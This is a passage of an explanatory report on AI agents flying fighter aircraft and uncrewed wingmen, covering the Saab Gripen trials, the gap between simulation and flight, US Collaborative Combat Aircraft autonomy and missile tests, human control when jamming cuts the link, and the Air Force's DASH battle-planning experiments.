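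On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the data on the other aircraft. The testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, according to DefenseMirror's *Saab Tests AI Co-Pilot in Gripen Fighter Jet for First Time*. They also removed command-and-control data, which normally reaches a fighter from elsewhere, such as a ground radar, so Centaur presumably had to rely more on its own jet's sensors.

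Accounts differ on the agent's role in firing. Saab says Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", which leaves the decision with a person. Taylor (2025), drawing on the companies' announcement, writes in *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* that the agent "issued fire commands" against the other Gripen. Both phrases could describe the same message on the pilot's display. Taylor also reports that a safety pilot was aboard and that the project took less than six months to reach flight.

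This is the most realistic published test in its sensors and opponent, since the target was a fighter and the agent had to plan a missile shot as well as reach a position. The evidence is still limited, because it comes largely from the two companies, covers three flights, and includes no results for either side. Saab hasn't published how often the Gripen D would have shot first.

In November 2026, Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that an agent controlled the aircraft in beyond-visual-range scenarios after its developers had trained such agents over millions of simulated flight hours. Neither Halldale nor Airforce Technology gives the number of flights, the opponent or the result, or says who was aboard. There was probably a pilot, since the Gripen E is a single-seat crewed fighter.

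NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, citing the trade magazine FlightGlobal, adds that Saab worked on the agents for two years, tested them in simulations with interference before flying them, and had them practise suppressing enemy air defences. This report is second-hand, and Halldale mentions only air combat. According to Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*, Saab expects operational testing or use within months. This is the manufacturer's forecast, and outsiders can't check whether the agents are ready from the flights Saab has described so far.

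### Chinese claims

The evidence that AI has flown Chinese fighters is weaker still. The War Zone wrote in 2024 that China's armed forces were "reportedly" working on projects with aims like those of ACE and AlphaDogfight, but it named no aircraft, date or test. The report is evidence of interest in AI pilots but doesn't establish that one has flown a Chinese fighter.

Chinese researchers train such agents in simulation, as Sun and Tan did, but a win rate in a simulator doesn't show how well an agent would fight in a real aircraft. China may also have flown agents in secret, just as the United States has kept its dogfight results secret.

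### What changes in the air

The simulation-to-flight gap is the difference between how an agent behaves in simulation and in a real aircraft. ACE's early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. Without such rules, a simulated F-16 can make turns that would break a real one, and an agent that wins with those turns will keep making them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team added structural limits before the live flights. Without those limits, some tactics that had beaten human pilots in simulation might have been impossible in a real jet.

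Other differences appeared only in flight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the company's agent approached too aggressively for gun attacks, presumably because the simulator had made fast approaches look more rewarding than they were. Test pilots suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance from the opponent. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

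An AI pilot may also get data less often in flight than it did in training. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes tests of a fixed-wing interceptor, which is not a fighter but has similar problems. The researchers trained its agent with 40 to 50 updates a second, but early flight tests supplied only 10 to 20. If two jets approach each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, the distance between them shrinks by about 35 feet between updates at 50 a second, and by about 176 feet at 10 a second. An agent trained on the faster updates would react to an outdated position with no way to tell that it was outdated.

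The interceptor's first flights went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent was flying wrongly or its sensors were giving it poor information about the target. To find out, they replaced the real target with a virtual one. The agent could intercept the virtual target, which suggested that sensing was the main problem. But in some of the six attempts against a stationary virtual target, the interceptor flew straight through it and then turned violently to find it again. Simulated fights had always ended at the hit, so the agent had never learned what to do afterwards.

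The X-62A also flew against a virtual target in December 2022. Such a test can show that the agent flies the aircraft properly before anyone adds a sensor or risks a collision, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have found a real aircraft.

### How the teams close the gap

The simplest correction is to fly, change the software and fly again. The Washington Times reports that the ACE team retrained its agents every day and reprogrammed them overnight. This is one reason so many lines of code were changed, which is not in itself a sign of progress. AFRL reports that engineers could also switch between agents aboard the X-62A within minutes, and so test the dogfighting and long-range agents within hours of each other.

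During Have Remy, when the agent did something unexpected in flight, Lockheed's engineers recreated the behaviour in simulation, found the cause and sent a corrected version to the aircraft within hours. They also tried software that monitors how closely an agent's flying matches what it did in the simulator. This could help because a safety pilot can feel that a turn is wrong but might not notice the agent gradually departing from its training.

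Another approach is to make the training less exact. Aerospace America describes Have Remy's simulations as simplified and randomised. In an invented example, the simulated jet might roll at 80 to 120 per cent of its normal rate and respond to the controls after 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. An agent that succeeds across that range can't depend on one value, so it has a better chance of coping with the real jet. It may also fly more cautiously than an agent tuned to one aircraft.

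Randomisation helps only with differences that the engineers thought to vary. Lockheed's claim of successful transfer means that the agent behaved in the air as it had in simulation. Whether that behaviour would defeat a real missile or pilot depends on how well the simulation represented those threats. If the simulated enemy was too easy, the agent will lose even if it flies exactly as it did in simulation.

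### From an intercept to combat

The T-38 in HAVE HEAT was a cooperative target. Its pilot was part of the test, and no published account mentions jamming, decoys or any attempt to escape. An enemy would try to avoid detection and might shoot first.

Search lists several ways in which combat can mislead a fighter's sensors. Warning receivers can report threats that don't exist, radars can confuse distances and speeds, and an infrared sensor can lose an aircraft that doesn't stand out against the sky. If an enemy blocks satellite navigation, the jet has to estimate its position from its own movements, and that estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the error reaches about 2,000 feet after 25 minutes, which is the same distance as the closest pass in the 2023 dogfights. In a test where the opponent supplies its own position, an error of that size could send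 the agent towards empty sky or towards the other jet.

A jammer that floods a radar with noise can hide an aircraft's distance while revealing its direction. One that sends back altered copies of the radar's pulses can make an aircraft appear nearer or further than it is. An agent trained only on tracks free of jamming might interpret a sudden jump in the track as a hard turn and manoeuvre in response. Radar jamming would not affect the infrared sensor used in HAVE HEAT, though cloud could still hide the target.

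Developers can put these conditions into simulations, but much of the open research leaves them out. Sun and Tan acknowledge that their simulator has incomplete models of countermeasures, communications and terrain that an aircraft can hide behind. An agent trained in it would have little practice with an opponent that drops decoys or disappears behind a mountain.

Human pilots also lose tracks and fall for decoys, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In a fair test, a pilot and an agent would have the same sensors, face the same jamming and fight an unrestricted opponent, and the win rate of each would be published. None of the published flights comes close to this. The Gripen D test used real sensors against a live opponent, but no result was published. The 2023 dogfights included a human for comparison, but the agent was given its opponent's position.

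## How much does an uncrewed wingman decide for itself?

Under the US Air Force's plan, an uncrewed wingman will choose its own turns and route, but a person will give it a task and decide whether it fires. The plan covers the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly with the service's crewed fighters. When AI agents flew the X-62A, a pilot in the cockpit could take over, but a CCA has no cockpit, so a person can intervene only by radio, which an enemy can jam.

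### Three layers of control

| Layer | Who provides it | What it decides in an intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | A fighter pilot or a ground operator | Which aircraft to intercept, and whether to fire |
| Mission autonomy | A software supplier | The route, when to turn and where to be when the target comes within missile range |
| Flight autonomy | The aircraft's manufacturer | How far to move the control surfaces and the throttle |

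The U.S. Air Force assigns flight autonomy to the aircraft's manufacturer and mission autonomy to a separate supplier. According to FlightGlobal (2026), the mission software will at first only use air-to-air weapons and communicate with crewed aircraft, including receiving orders from their pilots and sending back sensor data. Later generations of the aircraft should take on more tasks.

The separation makes the mission software easier to change. A fault in flight autonomy can crash the jet, so engineers must revise it very carefully. Smith (2026) reports in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that the Air Force can update mission software without affecting airworthiness. But airworthiness covers only whether the aircraft can fly safely, so a badly designed tactic could still take the jet within range of an enemy missile.

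### A shared interface

The mission software connects to the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for how the two exchange information. In a simplified example, the mission software sends a request for a heading of 040 degrees at 30,000 feet, and the aircraft sends back its position and fuel level in an agreed format. Any aircraft that follows the standard can carry out the request, even if its controls work differently. The Air Force published the standard in July 2026 so more companies could write software for it.

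Two mission software programs first flew on Collaborative Combat Aircraft in February 2026. FlightGlobal reports that Collins Aerospace's Sidekick flew on General Atomics' YFQ-42A on 12 February, and Shield AI's Hivemind flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A on 24 February. The flights showed only that each program worked on one aircraft, but officials quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presented them as proof that mission software does not have to be tied to one aircraft.

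Better evidence has appeared since. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a page on the portal that hosts the standard, summarises press reports that both programs have now flown on both prototypes. It also describes a flight in which the YFQ-44A switched in mid-air from Hivemind to Lattice, Anduril's own software.

Open Arsenal claims that A-GRA lets engineers move mission software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". That claim covers installation, and software that installs easily may still perform badly in combat. In Sun and Tan's simulations, tactics that worked well in an F-22 failed completely when the F-22's flight controller was set up for another aircraft. A-GRA should prevent that failure because each CCA keeps its manufacturer's flight autonomy. But the mission software still needs data on how tightly its new aircraft can turn and how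 fast it can accelerate, or it will plan manoeuvres the aircraft can't complete.

### An order from an F-22

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a crewed stealth fighter, directed an uncrewed YFQ-44A prototype in flight. The pilot sent "high-level tactical directives", and the YFQ-44A's own software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Both Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) prototypes had flown beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters had not controlled them, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026).

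The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the tasks or details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Earlier trials with the MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet that stood in for a CCA, give some idea of what such orders involve. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that in February 2026 an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20 to fly combat air patrols, change its waypoints and carry out simulated engagements.

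Suppose the F-22 pilot wants the wingman to patrol an area 30 nautical miles ahead. The order might pass through the system like this:

1. The pilot selects "patrol" on a cockpit display and marks the area. A data link carries the order to the wingman.
2. The wingman's mission autonomy plans a route to the area and an oval path within it. It chooses a height and speed that suit its radar and leave enough fuel to get home.
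3. Mission autonomy sends the first heading, height and speed to flight autonomy, which banks the jet and adjusts the throttle.
4. The wingman reports its position and anything its sensors detect. Mission autonomy keeps revising the path as the wind or the F-22's position changes.
5. If an unknown aircraft appears, the pilot can order an intercept, and the wingman plans a new route. Firing at the aircraft needs a further decision from a person.

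If an uncrewed wingman's software made decisions as often as Sun and Tan's simulated agent, it would make 1,500 during a ten-minute patrol while carrying out a single order from the pilot.

An uncrewed wingman decides some things for itself partly out of necessity. A fighter pilot already has to fly, manage sensors, assess threats and decide when to shoot, and Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* calls flying a second jet by hand "next to impossible". Even giving orders takes effort. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes an October 2025 trial in which the F-22 pilot commanded the MQ-20 with a tablet connected to a computing module in the fighter. SlashGear reports that a General Atomics vice-president admitted it was very hard to manage a tablet while flying and operating weapons.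 In the February trial, software running on the F-22 itself and a new pilot interface replaced the tablet and module.

The workload could also limit how many wingmen one pilot can direct. If each wingman needed ten seconds of attention a minute, four would take 40. The October 2026 test involved only one wingman, so it doesn't show how a pilot would cope with several.

Wingmen that coordinate among themselves would need fewer orders. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and had them practise tactics beyond visual range. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* dates the flight to 26 October and notes that the company did not disclose the number or types of aircraft. Without those details, it is hard to tell how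 difficult the coordination was.

### From prototypes to a fleet

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production as the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, dropping the "Y" that marks a prototype. It awarded the contracts four months early, according to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Military Times reports that the Air Force declined to disclose the contracts' value or how many of each aircraft the two companies will build.

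The Air Force is buying the mission software separately. Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI can compete for orders over six years. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month contests, after which the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

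The main supplier won't necessarily have a monopoly, because the Air Force can buy licences from any of the six companies during those six years. This gives the Air Force some protection if the main supplier's software performs poorly, as long as the other companies keep theirs up to date without the main contract. Anduril could supply both an aircraft and the software for its rival's aircraft.

The Air Force expects to buy more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade. It wants 500 by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. UA.News' *US Vengeance drone fires AIM-120 from internal bay for first time*, citing The War Zone, reports that the 500 are all first-generation aircraft.

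If the fleet is to grow from 150 at the end of 2030 to 500 at the end of 2032, the companies will have to deliver about 175 aircraft a year, more than the entire fleet at the end of 2030. Trevithick (2026) reports in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* that General Atomics has brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help increase production. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to buy CCAs and $1.37 billion for research and development, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

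The aircraft have begun to reach the people who will work out how to use them. Stassis reports that an FQ-42A arrived at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September 2026 for further tests. Both types were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, which should show more about how they work with the Air Force's existing aircraft.

### Missile shots

Uncrewed jets from three countries have fired air-to-air missiles since late 2025.

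| When | Aircraft | Missile | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| November or December 2025 | Kizilelma (Turkey) | Gökdoğan | Target drone |
| December 2025 | MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | AIM-120 | Jet-powered target drone |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A (United States) | AIM-120, inert | Digital |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A (United States) | AIM-120 | Digital |

In the July test, the YFQ-44A did not have to find its target. Mark Shushnar of Anduril said that the company's Lattice software "ingested a target track", an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired as instructed (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). He didn't say in that statement where the track came from.

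Some later reports credit the aircraft with a larger role than Anduril's original wording supports. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that the aircraft did most of the work of locating the target. *US Air Force* (2026), from the French-language outlet La Nouvelle Tribune, translates Shushnar's "ingested" with a verb that means "spotted".

An operator on the ground authorised the shot, according to New Atlas. The YFQ-44A then carried out the launch itself. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, General Dale White described this as executing the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". In the same statement, the Air Force promises that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". These descriptions are compatible if the operator decides to fire and the aircraft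 handles the steps that follow.

According to Air Force Times, an Air Force spokesperson said that the missile was inert, which presumably means it had a working motor but no warhead. The test is good evidence that the system can take an order to fire and launch a real missile. It doesn't show whether the aircraft's sensors would have found an enemy or whether the missile would have hit one, because there was no target in the air. La Nouvelle Tribune dates the test to 15 July, the day of the announcement, but a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026) suggests that the aircraft had already fired by 10 July.

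The YFQ-42A followed in November, after a crash had interrupted its flight tests earlier in the year. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* places the launch over the China Lake range in California, and Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports that this target was digital too. Unlike the YFQ-44A, which carries its missiles under its wings, the YFQ-42A fired from an internal weapons bay, which hides the missile from radar and reduces drag.

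Turkey and Australia had already fired at physical targets. Trevithick reports that Turkey's Kizilelma launched two missiles in December 2025, one of them at a target drone, while La Nouvelle Tribune dates the test to late November. On 9 December, a Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone. These were harder tests of the missile and its connection to the aircraft than the American shots. But a hit doesn't show how much the aircraft decided, because a jet that finds its own target and a jet that receives every instruction by radio can both shoot down a drone.

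The United States has yet to combine its two main tests. In July, an operator on the ground ordered a YFQ-44A to launch a real missile. In October, a pilot in the air directed the same type of aircraft in simulated combat. In war, the pilot would have to direct the aircraft and order it to launch real missiles while flying a fighter, possibly under attack.

### When the radio link fails

A human operator cannot command a CCA while an enemy is jamming the link, although the Air Force says that an operator keeps command "at all times". A person can still decide on every missile shot, but must do so before the link fails.

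Suppose an F-22 pilot orders an uncrewed wingman to intercept an enemy bomber 60 nautical miles away, and jamming cuts the link when the wingman is halfway there. Engineers could have programmed it to return home, continue the approved task or act on any new targets it finds.

Returning home is the most cautious choice, but it takes the wingman's weapons out of the fight. The YFQ-44A has one weapon mounting under each wing. If each holds one missile, an enemy who jams the links of four wingmen removes eight missiles without firing a shot. If the enemy also blocks satellite navigation, the drift that Search describes could put the jet 0.6 nautical miles off course after 45 minutes, close enough to find an airfield but not to land on its runway without other help. A less drastic rule would send the wingman to a safe area to wait for the link to return.

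Continuing the task lets the wingman keep fighting. If the pilot had already approved an attack on the bomber, the wingman could complete the intercept and fire, much as the LRASM anti-ship missile flies on alone to a ship its crew chose. The main danger is that the pilot can't cancel the attack, even though the target may turn out to be an airliner or a friendly fighter may move into the line of fire. A wingman also carries more than one weapon, and it can stay in the air much longer than a missile, which leaves more time for the situation to change.

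The wingman would have the most freedom if it could act on new targets. If two fighters appeared beside the bomber, the wingman could identify them as hostile and attack them without a person having chosen them. The Air Force has promised that CCAs will not use weapons this way. The wingman could still respond in other ways, such as evading the fighters or recording their radar signals for when the link returns.

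Tom's Hardware lists interference and interrupted instructions among the problems the Air Force still has to test. As part of the work on A-GRA, Merlin Labs is developing software to detect faults, recover from failures and adapt to changed missions, according to FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*.

### Does jamming lead to more delegation?

Jamming gives air forces a reason to let uncrewed aircraft decide more for themselves. Before the CCA programme began, *Designing Unmanned Systems with Greater Autonomy* (Gonzales and Harting, 2014), a report for the research organisation RAND, argued that more autonomy could help uncrewed systems survive and work against enemies with strong electronic warfare. An enemy who knows that a wingman can't fire without a link will attack the link. If that works, commanders will want wingmen that can fight without one, and each added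 permission to act alone may look small compared with losing the use of the aircraft's missiles.

A pilot can relieve part of this pressure by delegating the flying and keeping the decision to fire. Remote piloting needs a continuous link, while an order to patrol an area is short and could get through during a brief gap in the jamming. The wingman can also fly closer to the F-22. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so closing from 40 nautical miles to 10 makes the signal it receives 16 times as strong. If the jamming stays the same, that may be enough to restore the link, though the wingman can then no longer scout far ahead.

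Commanders can also set limits on a task beforehand, as White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" implies. A pilot might approve one shot at one tracked aircraft, inside a marked area, within the next five minutes. If the link fails or is jammed, the wingman can finish that attack because the pilot has already approved it, but it can't start another on its own.

How well this works depends on how narrow the limits are. With the order "Shoot down the aircraft on this track", the pilot chooses the target. "Shoot down any hostile aircraft in this area before 14:30" limits the place and time, but the wingman's software decides which aircraft are hostile. It could make the same mistakes as any other target-recognition software, and nobody would be able to correct them.

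Narrow approvals also go out of date quickly. A target flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute. If the wingman loses track of it for five minutes, it could be anywhere within 40 nautical miles, and an aircraft the wingman detects there may not be the one the pilot approved. Setting limits beforehand therefore suits a short attack in which the wingman's own sensors track the target throughout. On a patrol of several hours under constant jamming, approvals for individual targets would soon expire. The commander would have to leave the missiles unused or approve a whole class of targets, which would let the software choose which aircraft to shoot down.

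## Does faster computation win air battles?

Air forces are letting software make more decisions, partly because they expect the side that decides faster to win. Faster computation clearly helps in a dogfight, where a fraction of a second can matter. Most modern air battles depend more on who detects the other side first and whose missiles have the longer range, and quicker reactions add little to either.

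### The observe–orient–decide–act cycle

The idea that the faster side wins comes largely from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who developed it in briefings in the 1970s and 1980s. He described a fight as a repeated cycle in which each pilot observes the opponent, orients himself by working out what the observation means, decides what to do, and acts. If one pilot needs two seconds for each cycle and the other needs three, the faster pilot will often have started a new maneuver before the slower one has responded to the last, so the slower pilot's responses fit the situation less and less well.

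Boyd's theory drew partly on the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots believed they were beating the Soviet-built MiG-15 by a wide margin. The MiG climbed better, but the F-86 gave its pilot a better view and switched more quickly between manoeuvres. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, reports that F-86 pilots claimed 45 victories over Russian-flown MiGs between December 1950 and July 1951, but Russian records show only 19 losses. The Americans lost 14 F-86s. This narrow margin doesn't disprove Boyd's theory, but it is a weak example of it.

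Critics also object that the cycle is too general to test, because the winner of almost any fight looks faster in hindsight. They add that a side that misunderstands the situation will only make its mistake sooner. Boyd's defenders reply that he cared more about orientation than speed, and that the popular version of his theory leaves this out. Their reply is fair to Boyd but doesn't support the case for faster computers, which can quickly reach a wrong conclusion if their data are wrong.

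Surprise is another difficulty, because the cycle describes two opponents who respond to each other. Stillion cites a US Air Force analysis of 112 engagements in Vietnam, which found that 80 per cent of downed aircrew hadn't known an attack was coming. Erich Hartmann, a German pilot with 352 victories in the Second World War, used four steps: see, decide, attack, break away. Stillion calls them strikingly similar to Boyd's, but Hartmann aimed to hit opponents before they noticed him, so how fast they could decide hardly mattered.

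### Control, tactics and planning

How much a faster computer helps depends on how long the decision would otherwise take and what else has to happen before the decision takes effect.

| Kind of decision | Usual timescale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Fractions of a second | Keeping the nose pointed at a turning opponent |
| Tactical choice | Seconds to minutes | Firing now or waiting for a better shot |
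| Planning | Hours to days | Deciding which bombers attack which targets |

Software has a clear advantage in controlling the aircraft. When the X-62A and a crewed F-16 made their closest pass in 2023, probably closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. A person needs roughly 0.25 seconds to react even to an expected event, and in that time the jets would get 440 feet closer. An agent that updates its commands 50 times a second can respond after they have closed about 35 feet. This helps explain why AlphaDogfight, a contest of close gun attacks, suited software so well.

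A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second takes 80 seconds to fly 80 kilometres. A human reaction time of a quarter of a second is 0.3 per cent of that, and eliminating it would put the missile only 250 metres further along. Detecting the opponent from 10 kilometres farther away would be far more useful, because two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour need almost 19 seconds to cover that distance, about 75 times the reaction time.

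Tactical choices take longer than reflexes, so software can save more time on them. A pilot might spend ten seconds working out from a cluttered display whether to fire, and a program that did this in one second would help substantially. But a pilot who hesitates because the radar track might be an airliner needs another measurement, which faster computation can't provide.

### What decides air combat now

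Close manoeuvring has decided few recent air battles. Stillion collected records of 1,467 air-to-air victories credited to pilots between 1965 and 2013. Pilots scored more than 200 victories with guns in the 1970s but only 26 in the 1980s. Of the 59 victories since 1990, two were scored with guns, and most came from fights beyond visual range. The last time one combat jet shot down another with a gun was in May 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War.

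The most detailed figures come from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American and allied pilots shot down 33 Iraqi aeroplanes, 16 of them from beyond visual range. American pilots had to manoeuvre substantially to get into a firing position in only four of the other fights. In 27 of the 33 cases, a large radar aircraft detected and identified the enemy before the fighters did. On average, it identified the enemy more than 70 nautical miles from the fighters, whose own radars picked up targets at about 42.

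On the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, two Iraqi MiG-21s flew head-on at four US Navy F/A-18s, closing at 1,200 knots. A radar aircraft warned the Americans when the MiGs were 15 nautical miles away, 45 seconds before the two groups would meet. Within 20 seconds, two of the American pilots had each shot down a MiG. The warning gave them far more time than faster reflexes could have.

Pilots overclaim victories, and Stillion thinks the true number since 1965 may be less than half the number credited, although he expects the trend in weapons to hold. The Americans also had better training and more reliable missiles than the Iraqis, so early detection doesn't fully explain the Gulf War results. The Americans may not detect a stronger enemy first. According to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, Russian and especially Chinese forces now threaten Western air power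 more than they did in 2020. If both sides fly stealthy aircraft that radar detects only at short range, dogfights could become more common again.

The largest recent test was on 7 May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought beyond visual range with more than 100 aircraft, according to the Modern War Institute. The Aviationist (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that a Pakistani J-10C shot down at least one Indian Rafale with a PL-15 missile fired from roughly 200 kilometres away. Indian crews had assumed the missile's range was about 150 kilometres. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025), the Reuters investigation, identifies this intelligence failure as central to the loss. Software using the wrong range would have shown the Rafale pilots as safe, however fast it ran.

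Pakistani officials also credited a network that linked sensors in the air, on land and in space. According to Dawn, the network sent the J-10s radar data from a surveillance plane further back. Experts said this could have let the fighters switch off their own radars to avoid detection, but Pakistan's military didn't respond to requests for comment. Pakistan has an interest in praising its network, and it claimed more victories than outsiders could confirm. The Wire reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, found images verifying the loss of one Rafale.

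Computers are essential to such a network because they combine the measurements and send them to the fighters. Stillion cites a 2005 RAND study of simulated air combat, in which pilots with a data link as well as voice radio had more than twice the kill ratio of pilots with voice radio alone. The link gave them a better and earlier picture of the fight, which probably contributes more to winning at long range than any saving in reaction time.

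### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has measured how much AI speeds up planning in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants were mainly battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation and match them with tasks. In the first experiment, in April 2025, the battle managers worked through a simulated scenario without help, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with software that programmers had written during the two-week event (Henley 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Because the unaided round always came first, practice may explain part of the improvement.

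| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 (April 2025) | Decide which actions are possible against an object | Baseline | Seven times faster | Software about as often wrong as people |
| DASH-2 (2025) | Choose weapons for targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accounts differ |
| DASH-3 (September 2025) | Write a plan of attack or support | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; best tool 97% viable | No invented facts observed |
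| MASH (May 2026) | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one officer's estimate | Five or six tasks in the same time | Not published |

In DASH-2, the software produced plans about 400 times as fast as people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had faults, but Claude's is more useful to a commander because it identifies what a reviewer would have to catch.

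Checking takes up much of the time that the software saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three. Suppose seven of the ten are usable. The officer then gets one usable plan about every three minutes, compared with one every five minutes if people write the plans and all of them are usable. That is less than a twofold improvement, far below 400-fold.

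Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can compare 300 ways of hitting one target, so the software also has to rank them well. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, a rate at which 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. Henley writes that a single adjustment would have raised the rate to more than 90 per cent.

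The results of DASH-3 look much better for the software. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people. The human figure is suspiciously low for professionals, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) helps explain it. Organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting warship, along with about 20 pages of new material and an hour to work. One participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and rewritten the background documents so that its software could use them.

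The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools, and neither account gives scores for the rest. The experiment did little to test the fault that Claude had described. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. An American lieutenant who took part described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point.

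Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing such plans is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process. If every step took equally long, doing this one instantly would shorten the process by less than 8 per cent.

The Air Force tried to speed up more of the process in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH that connected three tools, each built by a different team. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* explains that the first tool identified possible actions against a target, the second chose weapons or other means, and the third added supporting aircraft and timings. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time.

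Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that early trends matched the previous gains in speed, but analysis was still under way. The estimate of five or six tasks in the time of one came from a captain comparing his team's work with the week before, so it also reflects a week's practice.

The evaluators judged whether plans were workable, but no published result shows whether a side using the software would have beaten an enemy. The Air Force seems to be moving towards that question. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a later DASH that used ideas from game theory and problems without a perfect answer. He adds that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". The account gives no speeds or error rates.

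### More targets than bombs

Faster planning can help a bomber catch a target that is about to move. Suppose a missile launcher will stay put for another 30 minutes, and a bomber 15 minutes away needs a plan before it sets off. If staff take 19 minutes to write the plan, as people did in DASH-3, the bomber arrives four minutes late. If they take one minute, it arrives with 14 minutes to spare, some of which a commander can use to decide whether to attack. But if the bomber is 40 minutes away, the launcher will be gone before it arrives, however fast the planning is.

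Ohlund gives another reason to want several plans. A bomber can often approach from different directions, each with its own dangers and need for tankers, jamming or attacks on air defences. If a tanker breaks down, an alternative that staff have already prepared could save the mission.

A longer target list is less useful, because the supply of aircraft and bombs soon limits how many targets can be attacked. Ten B-1s with 24 bombs each, flying every second day, can drop 120 bombs a day. Even at one bomb per target, they can attack at most 120 targets a day, whether the staff nominate 200 or Maven processes 5,000. At that rate, a stock of 3,000 bombs would run out in 25 days.

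Damage assessment has to keep up too. If analysts can assess only 80 of those 120 attacks a day, 400 are still unassessed after ten days. If one in five bombs failed, about 80 of the 400 targets are still working, but nobody knows which. Attacking all 400 again would take more than three days and waste about 320 bombs. Faster image analysis would help if satellites or drones can get clear pictures of the damage.

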